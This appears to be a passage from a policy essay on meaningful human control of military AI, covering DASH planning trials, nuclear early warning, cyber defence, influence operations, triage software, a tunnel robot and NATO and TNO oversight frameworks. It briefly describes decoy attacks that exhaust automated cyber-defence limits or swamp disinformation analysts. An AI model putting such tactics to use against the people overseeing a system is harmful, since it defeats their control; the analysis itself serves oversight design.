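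That is sensible, but it makes the ranking much more important than the overall validity rate, because unsound plans may not be spread evenly through the list. A plan that leaves out refuelling time will look faster than one that includes it. If the software ranks plans by speed and all nine unsound plans contain this mistake, they could take the first nine places. An officer who reads the top five would then find no workable plan, even though 97% of the list is sound. Other mistakes could push unsound plans to the bottom. The organisers could find out which happens by reporting the validity of the highest-ranked options separately.

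Faster planning also makes staff cuts tempting. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* uses the DASH 3 result to argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information while largely preserving the part that coordinates and answers for it. The article warns against removing too much expertise and proposes a pilot in one headquarters first. The pilot would need to track who still finds errors, since the officers who used to produce the information may be the most likely to notice a wrong fuel figure.

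### Whether the trials measured the team

A commander carries out one plan, so the best measure of a human-machine team is the quality of the plan it chooses. The first two trials compared people working alone with people using the tools, and the first reported how much faster the team became. But the published error rates and the 97% figure describe the software's answers rather than the plans the teams chose. A team could do better than the software if operators caught the bad options, or worse if they discarded good ones and acted on a bad one.

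First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said in the official article about it that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. If people had to finish those plans, any comparison with the 19 minutes that people took without AI should include the time they spent finishing them.

Henley writes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that participants in MASH served as "expert evaluators" who tested the AI's logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, but the article doesn't say what share of bad plans they caught. People whose job is to find faults also search more carefully than people who need a plan in the next ten minutes. To measure detection, the organisers could give crews twenty plans for relocating the tankers, four of which use an airfield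 without the right fuel, then count how many of the four flawed plans and how many of the sound ones the crews reject. The aircraft experiment with West Point cadets likewise deliberately gave some of them wrong advice.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who is responsible for the Air Force's battle-management programmes, recommends keeping uses of AI narrow enough that operators have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and so can still check them. This approach would work for a tool that assigns parking spaces. It is poorly suited to the multi-domain problems in the trials, because the organisers chose them to take operators beyond what they knew.

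Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. The trial led him to consider a satellite, which would not put an aircrew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. In his case the trial worked against the tunnel vision that worries van den Bosch and Roelofs, but the problem of poor understanding remained, because he was not well placed to judge whether a satellite was a good option. A Space Force officer could judge that, and the 2026 trials included some in the crews, but a small headquarters may not have one on duty at 04:00.

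### Who sets the ranking criteria

Ohlund said the DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations according to "the commander's intent and the evolving situation". The commander's intent is usually a short written statement, but a scoring program needs numbers, so somebody has to decide how much weight each part of the statement carries. In its report on the trial, DefenseScoop didn't say who made that decision.

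Suppose the commander of the tankers writes that the aircraft must return to service quickly and without undue risk. The software scores three of the airfields from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety. One programmer gives speed 70% of the weight, and another gives it 30%.

| Airfield | Speed | Safety | Total with 70% on speed | Total with 30% on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
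| Coast | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| South | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The ranking reverses completely, although the facts about the airfields are the same and both weightings are consistent with what the commander wrote. Neither weighting includes the relief flights that also use Coast, because nobody scored them.

Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, wants the software to work "behind the glass, mostly transparent to" operators and to offer them options that counterbalance human biases. By "transparent" he seems to mean that operators would hardly notice the software. This would keep their screens simple but also hide the weights, which reflect the preferences of whoever chose them.

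Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who packages the options for a general, and he wants to offer commanders a "menu of decisions". Human staffs have always influenced commanders by choosing what to show them, often without stating their criteria. Software could be more open, because it can show the weights behind its ranking and recalculate it when the commander changes them. A commander who sees only the first ranking may think North is the best airfield, when it is best only for someone who weights speed above safety.

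## Control in nuclear warning, cyber and information operations, medicine and unarmed robots

Each of these fields makes a different condition of control hard to meet, so a remedy that works in one may be useless in another. A commander who doubts a ranking of airfields can ask for another with different weights, but a president warned of a nuclear attack has only minutes to find out whether the warning is true, and a medic with two dying patients can't send for a second surgeon.

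### Faster warning, slower checking

Early-warning centres watch for missile launches with satellites and radar. AI could sort the signals faster and so give national leaders more time to decide. The step that people need to control is the judgement that a signal means an attack. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection would help them, because someone still has to check what the AI has detected. Their argument comes down to a subtraction:

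Net time = time saved by faster detection − extra time spent verifying the alert

All of this must happen during the missile's flight, which typically lasts less than 30 minutes. "Extra" means beyond the verification that staff also do for alarms from systems without AI. The table uses invented times for a 25-minute flight.

| | Minutes to detect | Minutes to verify | Minutes left to decide | Net time |
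|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 4 | 15 | |
| With AI, quick check | 2 | 6 | 17 | +2 |
| With AI, slow check | 2 | 10 | 13 | −2 |

Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons why the check could be slow. Staff can't tell from a high accuracy score in tests whether a particular alert is right. AI systems also make mistakes that a person looking at the same image would easily avoid, so staff can't rely on their sense of what an error looks like. They may also be unable to find out why the system raised the alarm, because nobody can follow the network's workings.

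People would still need to check alerts from better software, because most alerts are false when the real event is rare, as with the brigade's vehicles. If a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, there would still be about ten for every real attack. In a crisis an attack is more likely, which makes an alert more credible but a false one more dangerous.

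A defender of AI support could reply that Amoroso and colleagues look only at the time AI adds to verification, when it could also save time. Software might compare satellite and radar data in seconds rather than the minutes people need, and staff could brief the president while the check was still running. AI could also look for preparations in the days before a launch, when there is no incoming missile to limit the time for analysis. The reply is strong for detecting preparations. For the other uses, it depends on whether the check is independent of the alert. If one program raises the alarm and then confirms it from the same data, staff get a faster answer but very little new information.

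Neither side has published timings that would settle the matter. An early-warning centre could collect them by replaying old false alarms and simulated attacks to crews with and without AI, and measuring how long the crews took and how often they were right.

The best-known false alarm shows how a person can quickly check a warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He relied on knowledge about war that wasn't built into the satellite system. Today AI could offer a similar argument for doubting the alarm, but it could also offer a fluent one for believing it.

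A mistake would also have legal consequences. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it left open whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A false alert could convince a leader that her state was in that situation. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have mostly discussed such honest mistakes in connection with cyberattacks, where the consequences are usually much smaller.

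### Warning and launch authority

A nuclear warning is information about what seems to be happening, while launch authority is the power to order a response. Using AI for warning therefore does not give it authority to launch missiles. But even if a state reserves that authority for its president, her control is only nominal if her only evidence is an alert she has no time to question.

Most public promises about human control of nuclear weapons cover only the decision to use them. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision, and India took the same position at the UN in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*. A government could keep such a promise while AI produced the entire warning of an attack. The United States, Britain and France made a broader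 promise in 2022. It covers every action critical to "informing" or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which includes warning of an attack.

These are political statements. They set up no inspections, and a later government can drop them.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. These systems connect leaders with their sensors and weapons. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted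 against, and the Singaporean research school RSIS lists China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained.

The vote shows that the states with nuclear weapons haven't accepted a common rule for the systems behind the decision to use them. It doesn't show that six nuclear powers want machines to make that decision, since three of them had promised the opposite. The resolution begins by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons, and a state that relies on them may object to that sentence alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution, which isn't binding, as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

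Progress since then has been slight. Amoroso and colleagues want the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process to take up the question, but the treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*. At another conference, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control and named early warning among the systems that worried them. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

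### Cyber defence at machine speed

A person has a few minutes to respond to a nuclear warning but may have no time to respond to a cyber attack. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, doubles the number of infected machines on a military base every 30 seconds. An officer who takes five minutes to read the alert and approve a response will be too late, because the worm will have spread from one machine to 1,024. Software with permission to act can disconnect an infected machine almost at once.

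Time to act is therefore the first thing people lose, so they have to rely on prior control. They decide beforehand which computers the software may disconnect and when it must wait for approval. For this base, the rules might allow the software to disconnect up to 50 office computers in ten minutes, but never the server that dispatches ambulances.

Each of these rules has a drawback. The limit of 50 stops a faulty detector from shutting down the whole base, but it would also keep the software from acting on every infected machine if the worm had reached 64 before it was detected. The exemption keeps the ambulances moving but also gives an attacker a good place to hide. Rules also go out of date. If the clinic moved its patient records to an ordinary office computer this morning, the software will treat that computer like any other.

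Opponents can also exploit the rules. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger describe decoy attacks of this kind on software that detects disinformation, and the same method could work here. An attacker who knew the rules could fake signs of infection on 50 uninfected computers to use up the software's allowance, then release the real worm. The base could keep its rules secret, but an attacker may be able to infer them by watching how the software reacts.

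Whether prior control alone counts as meaningful depends on the definition. Kosack and Krüger say that deciding when and how to use a system is not enough, and that someone must also be able to intervene while it runs. DiNapoli's definition would accept prior control alone, because it lets strong control at one stage make up for weak control at another. If Kosack and Krüger's definition were applied strictly to the first seconds of a cyberattack, it would rule out the only defence that is fast enough. Their definition makes more sense a few minutes later, when an officer can review what the software did and reconnect any machines it disconnected by mistake.

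Prior control is acceptable here because disconnected computers can be reconnected. If the software disconnects a healthy computer, someone loses a few minutes' work. Letting it wipe disks would require much stronger evidence that it was right.

Striking back at the attacker is a different decision. The attack may have come through a hospital's computers in a third country, and finding out who sent it can take far longer than stopping it. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), who study defences against online influence campaigns, class retaliation as high risk because it could harm civilians. Retaliation is also less urgent, since disconnecting the infected machines has already limited the damage. A base can reasonably automate its own defence and leave any counterattack to people with the authority to order one.

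### Information operations and beliefs

Influence campaigns try to shape what people believe. Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making An Impact* that human control may be particularly important in these campaigns because they are sensitive and centre on people. The paper comes from HFM-377, a symposium on influence campaigns held by NATO's research organisation.

Van Diggelen and colleagues analyse a case from Sydney that shows how such effects spread. On 13 April 2024 a man stabbed six people to death in a shopping centre. Accounts on X and Telegram falsely named a Jewish university student as the killer, and he faced online anger for about 14 hours. The television channel 7 News repeated the claim. The student's father denied it on X, and some of the account holders later apologised and deleted their posts. By then the student's name had been mentioned 72,000 times, in many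 cases by people trying to correct the story. Early forensic work suggested that one of the accounts belonged to a wider influence operation.

Deleting a post doesn't remove copies of it or change the beliefs of people who read it and never saw the correction. Even the corrections repeated the student's name. The ability to predict therefore fails first in this field. An artillery officer can estimate where a shell will land, but nobody can predict as confidently who will repeat a message, what they will add, or whether a crowd will act on it.

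The symposium's summary, NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, recommends that the effects of influence operations "take precedence over the truthfulness of information". This is sensible for a defender, because a campaign can do harm with selected true facts. But it also makes control harder, because an officer can often check whether a claim is false before she acts, while its effect on the public may become clear only afterwards, if at all. A force that applied the same principle to its own messages could also use it to justify lying when a lie would be useful.

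van Diggelen and colleagues rated the risks of using AI in attack and defence, drawing on workshops with ten experts in Adelaide. They call the ratings an initial assessment. The table shows a selection.

| Use of AI | Main danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker: manipulating readers through psychological techniques | Exploiting vulnerable people | Extreme |
| Defender: detecting hostile accounts and posts | Labelling innocent people as offenders | High |
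| Defender: banning users or deleting posts | Restricting free speech unjustly | High |
| Defender: retaliating in kind | Failing to spare civilians | High |
| Defender: slowing the spread of a post | Bias against vulnerable groups | Medium |
| Defender: teaching users to spot manipulation | Manipulating the users | Medium |

They advise defenders to prefer the medium-risk measures and to ban or delete only when necessary. Two of the ratings are open to question. Retaliation gets a lower risk rating than the attack it answers because its purpose is to deter, but the people it manipulates are just as vulnerable. Slowing the spread of a post may also be riskier than its rating suggests, because the person who wrote it may never find out that she has something to complain about, as she would if the post were deleted.

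Kosack and Krüger propose a warning system that would put people at the steps where judgement matters most. Software would find suspect posts and collect data about the accounts behind them. It would then look for a pattern that suggests an organised campaign, and an operator could redirect this search to neglected regions or topics. The operator would also decide whether the pattern was a real campaign, and if it was, the software would send the alert automatically. The system exists only as a concept, so nobody has tested how well this division of work performs.

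Its operators would have to recognise decoys, which are fake campaigns that match the pattern without trying to persuade anyone. Kosack and Krüger think an expert in international politics could recognise them by their careless details. That may be true of a single decoy, but generative AI lets an opponent produce many of them. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, she can judge 96 in an eight-hour shift without a break, so an opponent who triggered 1,000 alerts a day would keep more than ten analysts busy. Kosack and Krüger also warn that operators without enough time will rubber-stamp the results. The operators are also part of the audience, because they read hostile messages all day and have political opinions of their own.

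Control over information also raises the question of who should have it. A commander doesn't need the enemy's consent to control a weapon, but a system that removes posts has power over the citizens it is supposed to protect. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that users must be willing to accept the people in control. They suggest giving control to a government body that transparently represents an elected government, to users who help shape the system's behaviour, or to leaders of online communities. Each of these options can fail. For example, an elected government may want to suppress criticism of itself, and community leaders may protect their friends. Allowing appeals to someone outside the organisation that removed the post would help with both problems, although an appeal would come too late to stop a rumour.

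### Triage without a right answer

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many patients for the available staff. These decisions can determine who lives, even though they involve no use of force. DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, deals with decisions like these, where trusted experts disagree and nobody can say which answer is correct. Its researchers try to measure what guides a trusted person's decisions and to build software that decides in the same way. They also study whether people are more willing to delegate to software that decides as they would.

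A small example shows why experts might disagree. A field hospital has one surgical team and two wounded soldiers, and an AI system estimates these chances of survival:

| Patient | If treated first | If treated second |
|---|---|---|
| Leg wound | 90% | 50% |
| Chest wound | 40% | 10% |

Treating the leg wound first gives an expected 1.0 survivors (0.9 + 0.1), and treating the chest wound first gives 0.9 (0.4 + 0.5). Surgeons who understand these figures can still choose differently, because one who wants to save as many people as possible will start with the leg, while one who believes that the patient in greatest danger comes first will start with the chest.

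The figures may also be wrong. If the soldier with the leg wound actually has a 65% chance after waiting, treating the chest wound first gives 1.05 expected survivors, and both surgeons would choose it. A medic whose screen shows only "leg wound first" can't tell whether the software has applied a principle she rejects or an estimate she could correct. Her understanding of the system fails first, though she will soon run out of time as well.

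In the Moment at least treats the principle as something to identify and choose, whereas the software that ranked airfields did not show its weights. But matching software to a trusted person doesn't settle whose principles it should follow. The day surgeon and the night surgeon may have different principles, and the patients chose neither surgeon. A wounded prisoner has particular reason to care whose principles the software follows. People's willingness to delegate a decision to software is also weak evidence that the software should be trusted with it, because people may like a system that shares their mistakes.

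Triage also complicates the principled argument for limiting meaningful human control to weapons, which is that a machine shouldn't decide who dies. Someone who holds this view about air strikes has to explain why it wouldn't apply in a field hospital. One answer is that an attacker intends to kill, while a medic withholds help because there isn't enough for everyone. This moral difference is real and may justify giving software a larger part in triage, but choosing between two patients still isn't as routine as choosing between two fuel routes.

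Requiring a doctor to approve every decision could cause deaths. If a missile strike wounded sixty people and only one doctor was available, most patients would wait for her approval as well as for treatment. Software could sort them immediately while she reviewed the cases where the principles conflicted or the estimates were close, but it would have to show her which cases those were.

### A robot in a tunnel

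NATO's HFM-322 workshop on meaningful human control included a scenario about a robot in a tunnel. In a hypothetical version, an explosion has trapped soldiers underground, and a sergeant sends in an unarmed robot with a lamp, a camera and a gripper. She steers it by radio until it rounds a bend and she loses the signal. She can no longer affect the robot, and without the camera picture she no longer understands the situation.

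She had prepared for a loss of contact. The robot may search for another 300 metres without a signal, must not lift anything that might support the roof, and must come back to report what it finds. At the end of the 300 metres it finds a man with a beam across his legs. Lifting the beam could free him or bring the roof down. The robot moves at half a metre per second, so it needs ten minutes to return to where it lost the signal and another ten to get back to him.

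When the sergeant forbade the robot to lift anything, she decided what would happen to this man before she knew he was there. The rule may still have been right, since she couldn't judge the roof and had no evidence that the robot could. But she might have set a different rule if she had thought about a trapped survivor rather than about damage to the tunnel. More instructions could not have restored her control, but she could have given the robot small radio relays to drop as it went, which would have.

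Ordering the robot to stop when it loses contact would be worse. The passage is only slightly wider than the robot, so a stationary robot would block the way out for anyone who could still crawl. Survivors might also follow its lamp because they believe it is leading them to the exit, so even an unarmed robot could harm them by going the wrong way.

### What carries over from weapons

| Field | What people need to control | What fails first | Proposed remedy |
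|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | The judgement that an alert means an attack | Time to verify | Human control over warning as well as launch |
| Cyber defence | What the software may disconnect | Time to act | Limits set in advance |
| Information operations | Messages, removals and their effects on the public | Ability to predict | Milder measures first, and controllers whom users accept |
| Triage | Who receives treatment first | Understanding of the system | Software matched to trusted decision-makers |
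| Tunnel robot | What the robot does out of contact | Ability to affect the system | Limits and instructions for a lost signal |

Some conditions for human control of weapons apply in all these fields with little change. People need an accurate picture of the situation and enough knowledge of the system to recognise when it is likely to fail. Someone also has to be accountable for the result, whether it is a missile alert or a blocked tunnel.

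Prior control can replace a person's judgement only where someone can state acceptable limits without knowing the particular case. In cyber defence and in the tunnel, people can do most of their thinking beforehand because they can list the actions they would accept. In nuclear warning, a government can decide in advance how its staff will check an alert, but it can't also decide what would follow without handing over the launch decision that it promised to keep.

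The power to stop a system needs the most change beyond the use of force. Stopping an attack usually spares the people it would have hit, although switching off an air defence system can also lead to deaths. In other fields, switching a system off is often dangerous because it can leave a country without warning of an attack, a network open to a worm, or sixty patients untriaged. These fields need an acceptable fallback, such as older sensors, a disconnected network or a paper triage chart, and staff who still know how to use it.

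Debates about weapons also pay little attention to undoing mistakes, because nobody can undo a death. Outside weapons, people can often undo a system's mistakes, and whether they can should affect how much freedom the system gets. An officer can reconnect a wrongly disconnected computer within minutes. The student in Sydney got an apology, but nobody could take back the 72,000 mentions of his name.

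## How control is built into systems, staffs and procedures

A paper triage chart is a workable fallback only if somebody has printed it, taught the medics to use it and decided when they should switch to it. Different people do these jobs, some of them months before an attack. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) think that control in general emerges from what many people do with a system over a long time, so an engineer can't install it as a feature.

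Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path from a government's decision to go to war to the execution of an attack into 24 stages. If people at many of these stages shape the outcome, a designer who improves only the last operator's screen will miss most of the places where people can lose control. People can also have control of the same software in one headquarters but not in another with less time or worse data. Buyers therefore have to plan for staff, procedures and orders as well as software, and check that people still have control when any of these changes, rather than rely on a certificate issued on delivery.

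### A grid for a casualty-evacuation planner

A hypothetical division uses AI software to evacuate its wounded. Units report their casualties, and the software assigns each patient a hospital and a seat in a helicopter or ambulance. The chief surgeon sets the medical priorities, and a dispatcher supervises the software at night.

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum devised a framework to help find everyone who can influence such a system. They made it for autonomous weapons, but Boardman and McNeish argue that it suits other military AI because none of its categories is specific to weapons. It has three layers. The governance layer covers laws, policies and the chain of command. The socio-technical layer covers how people work with the software, including training and procedures, and the engineering layer covers the software itself. People can act in each layer before, during and after deployment,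 which gives nine cells. The table adapts Boardman and McNeish's general examples to the planner.

| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawyers and the chief surgeon require equal priority for prisoners with equal injuries | The commander's orders name who may overrule the planner | The medical service reviews whether its rules worked and shares the findings |
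| Socio-technical | Dispatchers practise with missing and false reports | Dispatchers follow a set procedure for taking over and record every change | Medics and dispatchers study cases in which a patient waited too long |
| Engineering | Testers run the planner with failed radio links | Engineers set limits for the mission and retest after every update | Engineers correct the data before they retrain the software |

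The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects best practices for policymakers, users and developers, who correspond roughly to the layers.

Connecting the nine cells is harder than filling them in. The rule on prisoners has no effect until an engineer builds it into the software, perhaps by hiding each patient's nationality from the planner. But a prisoner travels with a guard and so takes up two seats, which means that software designed to move as many patients as possible on each flight will tend to leave him until last, even if it has no data on who is a prisoner. Prisoners then wait longer even though the lawyers, the surgeon and the engineer have all done what their cells required.

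TNO's position paper *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) helps explain what went wrong. TNO requires an AI system to have an objective consistent with that of the whole human-AI team, and enough knowledge of the world to reason about the effects of its actions. The planner has neither, because it maximises patients per flight, which isn't quite what the surgeon wants, and its data don't include the option of sending guards by road.

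### Making the planner observable, predictable and directable

Designers of human-machine teams often start by requiring that people be able to see what the machine is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and change what it does (directability).

To make the planner observable, its designers can list the decisions the dispatcher has to make and the facts she needs for each. She has to know which helicopters the software counts as free, how old each casualty report is and which units have gone silent. A map with moving symbols would show her little more than where the helicopters are.

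Designers can test predictability only with people. During an exercise, a trainer can take away a helicopter and ask the dispatcher what the planner will do next. If she is usually wrong, she needs more practice or the software needs simpler rules. The sample requirements that Boardman and McNeish reproduce from NATO's HFM-330 group also require the system to give trained users enough information to understand the situation it is likely to meet while it acts unsupervised. A dispatcher who leaves her desk for an hour should therefore know roughly how many casualties and flights to expect in that time.

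Directability depends on controls that work in time. A "hold" button is of little use if the planner has already sent the pilot his instructions and cannot recall them. The dispatcher also needs to be able to make small changes, such as keeping one helicopter in reserve, because if her only control is the off switch, she will hesitate to use it.

HFM-330 left the thresholds to each project, so the division has to choose its own. It might require that nine out of ten trained dispatchers correctly predict the planner's next assignment after a helicopter is lost. No engineering method can determine whether nine out of ten is enough, so the medical staff have to judge that, because they know how a wrong guess would harm a patient.

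### Who does what, and when the work changes hands

Van Diggelen and colleagues use "team design patterns", which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines can share a task. They start from a strict rule that people make all the moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision a person made earlier.

A surveillance drone illustrates the choice between patterns. Its operator can watch the video and take over when civilians appear, then weigh their privacy against a thorough search. Or, before take-off, she can set a rule against flying low over civilians and leave the drone to operate within that limit. The table applies four of the patterns to the evacuation planner.

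| Pattern | In the evacuation planner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches and takes over | The dispatcher steps in when two patients compete for the last seat | She notices too late |
| A person decides beforehand | The surgeon sets the priorities and the software applies them | A case arises that he did not foresee |
| A person decides beforehand and another confirms | The surgeon sets the priorities and the dispatcher releases each flight | Approvals pile up |
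| The machine flags the moral question | The software holds the flight and alerts the dispatcher when two patients compete | It fails to recognise such a case |

A pattern also needs conditions for the handover. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people a task they have no time to understand, as when a self-driving car suddenly returns control in difficult traffic. For the planner, the pattern could require the software to show both patients' details with the alert and to pass the case to the duty surgeon if the dispatcher doesn't answer within two minutes. If the case weren't passed on, a helicopter could wait on the ground while the dispatcher was away.

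The rule that machines make no moral decisions is hard to apply to evacuation. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, and they count safety among those values. Nearly every evacuation affects somebody's safety, so the software could assign flights only if it was carrying out what the surgeon had already decided. They admit this boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out its crew's decision, but an intelligent mine that recognises ships by their sound may have some freedom of interpretation, and experts have to judge how much. The planner is more like the mine because, even when instructed to take the most urgent first, it has to work out how urgent a case is from a report that says only "leg injury, conscious".

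They also describe a pattern in which the machine itself makes moral decisions, using a model of human values. They considered the technology immature in 2023, but thought this pattern might be the only feasible kind of prior control for highly capable machines in complex tasks. An army that adopted it would still have to decide whose values to model, because people's values differ, as the two surgeons' principles of triage did.

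### Limits and stopping conditions

Prior control gives people time to think, while real-time control lets them see the particular case. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. Boardman and McNeish describe limits on time, area and behaviour, along with conditions under which a system must stop. The division could set these up in four steps:

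1. It limits the planner to flights south of the river until 06:00, and lets it redirect empty helicopters but not those with a patient on board.
2. It orders the planner to stop assigning flights to a sector if the units there have been silent for 15 minutes, or if two reports put the same patient in different places.
3. It decides what happens after a stop. The dispatcher assigns that sector's flights by hand while the planner continues elsewhere.
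4. It triggers every stop in an exercise, to check that the software obeys and that the dispatcher can cope.

Navies already limit some systems to certain contexts. Goalkeeper, a Thales gun that protects ships from missiles, can fire without a human command. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that crews use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where the targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. The researchers prefer such limits to a general ban because a ban would also remove the system's benefits where it is safe.

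CSET advises commanders on scope, data and training, which all matter before a commander accepts the planner's limits. On scope, she can ask which areas, times and kinds of casualty it has been tested for. On data, she can ask where its records come from. If they come from wars in which helicopters flew unopposed, its estimated flight times will be too short once the enemy has air defences. Training should include nights when the planner is wrong, because dispatchers who practise only with correct plans don't learn to catch bad ones.

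How much human control slows an operation depends on how often people have to act. Suppose 20 patients need evacuation at once, each on a separate flight, and the dispatcher takes 90 seconds to check an assignment. If she has to approve all of them, the last flight leaves half an hour late. If the stopping conditions send her only four, the last of those flights leaves six minutes late and the other 16 leave immediately. The time saved is worth it only if the software picks the right four. If it misses a patient whose report is wrong, nobody checks his case. A dispatcher who had to approve all 20 might have caught the mistake, although by the fifteenth she might also have been approving assignments without reading them.

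### Sending experience back to the people who set the rules

The prisoners' longer waits would probably come to light only after some weeks of use. Someone then has to pass the discovery to people who can do something about it. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, propose a method for this, developed at TNO. It consists of four linked loops:

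- In the governance loop, which is the slowest, officials set laws, policies and principles.
- In the design loop, users, lawyers, engineers and others turn these into roles and requirements.
- In the development loop, engineers build and test the software, and trainers prepare the people who will use it.
- In the operation loop, staff configure the system for a mission, use it and review what happened.

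People in the slower loops set the terms for the faster ones, and those in the faster loops report problems back.

In the division, the dispatchers' records show that patients with guards waited 50 minutes longer on average. An engineer could fix this in an afternoon by giving these patients higher priority, but would then be deciding how much a prisoner's wait matters compared with everyone else's. Heijnen and colleagues don't want developers to settle such questions alone, so the question goes back to the surgeon, the lawyers and the dispatchers, who propose sending guards by road. That takes vehicles from another unit, so the commander has to approve it. The engineers then get a new requirement, and the dispatchers have a new procedure to practise.

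This is slower than the engineer's fix, and prisoners keep waiting. The commander could allow a temporary change with an expiry date, but only if somebody makes sure it expires.

Between development and operation, staff have to adapt a finished system to a particular mission, and Heijnen and colleagues write that methods to support this work are lacking. In the division, this work happens on the evening when someone types in the river, the 06:00 deadline and the 15 minutes of silence. Much of the planner's prior control therefore depends on a step for which designers can offer little guidance.

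Heijnen and colleagues also list 15 methods and functions for use in the loops, with the time between each act of control and its effect. Eleven take more than a day, including the selection of training data and the training of soldiers. Two take between ten seconds and a day, such as planning a mission together with the AI. Only taking over by remote control and adjusting the level of automation to the operator's workload work in under ten seconds. At 03:00, most of the methods are too slow for the dispatcher to use, so he or she has to work with the results of their earlier use. Heijnen and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods guarantees ethical behaviour, and in 2024 they were still testing how well the methods apply to realistic cases.

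### NATO's 17 approaches and the bowtie

The HFM-330 group set out its conclusions in NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), which NATO released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group distinguishes control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), by who exercises it (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. The surgeon controls the planner beforehand and indirectly, and he shares that control with others.

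Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the group identified 17 potential methods for securing control, ranging from design guidelines to metrics for situational awareness and training for organisations. Guidelines help engineers before they build anything, metrics help testers find out what an operator has understood, and training prepares the staff around the operator. The division would need all three, since a well-designed screen is of little help to a dispatcher who has never practised with it.

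The group uses a "bowtie" model, named after the shape of its diagram, to show how the methods relate to each other. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), which several of the group's members helped to write, presents the model as a map. The map connects one person and one machine to larger and larger surroundings: other systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to balance the local view against the global one. Sending every patient to the nearest hospital may look ideal to the dispatcher, but at the level of the organisation it could fill one hospital while another stands half empty.

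A map like this helps a project find people it has forgotten to consult, but it doesn't show a commander with a limited budget which of the 17 methods to choose. The group says that no solution works everywhere and hopes its methods will be a basis for further research. In the summary of its symposium on information warfare, NATO STO also called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control and worried that human factors would again become the "first victim of speed".

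### What soldiers have tried

The most direct evidence from military users is a small trial at TNO. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers walk through an imaginary mission on a treadmill in a virtual-reality laboratory. After an explosion in a block of flats, teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots had to search for victims or gather intelligence on possible attackers. The simulated robots had the abilities that the researchers expected real robots to have in about eight years.

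Several participants considered meaningful human control important but didn't want it to increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. They also said they felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In response, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested more prior control as one way to meet it. The two concerns conflict, because a soldier who wants fewer messages from the robot also wants to know what it is doing behind a wall. A display that she can check when she chooses might satisfy both, provided she has a hand free to use it.

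The trial could not show that the team design patterns work, because it took place early in the design process, before the researchers had chosen any patterns for the teams. The evidence for observability is stronger, since the transparency experiments compared displays and counted people's errors. Van Diggelen and Heijnen argue for the patterns and the feedback loop mainly through reasoning and illustrative scenarios.

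Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for future trials. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt they had, check whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and ask them afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate. Hindsight can bias the answers to the last question. A dispatcher whose patients all survived will probably approve of how the team decided, even if two of them survived by luck.

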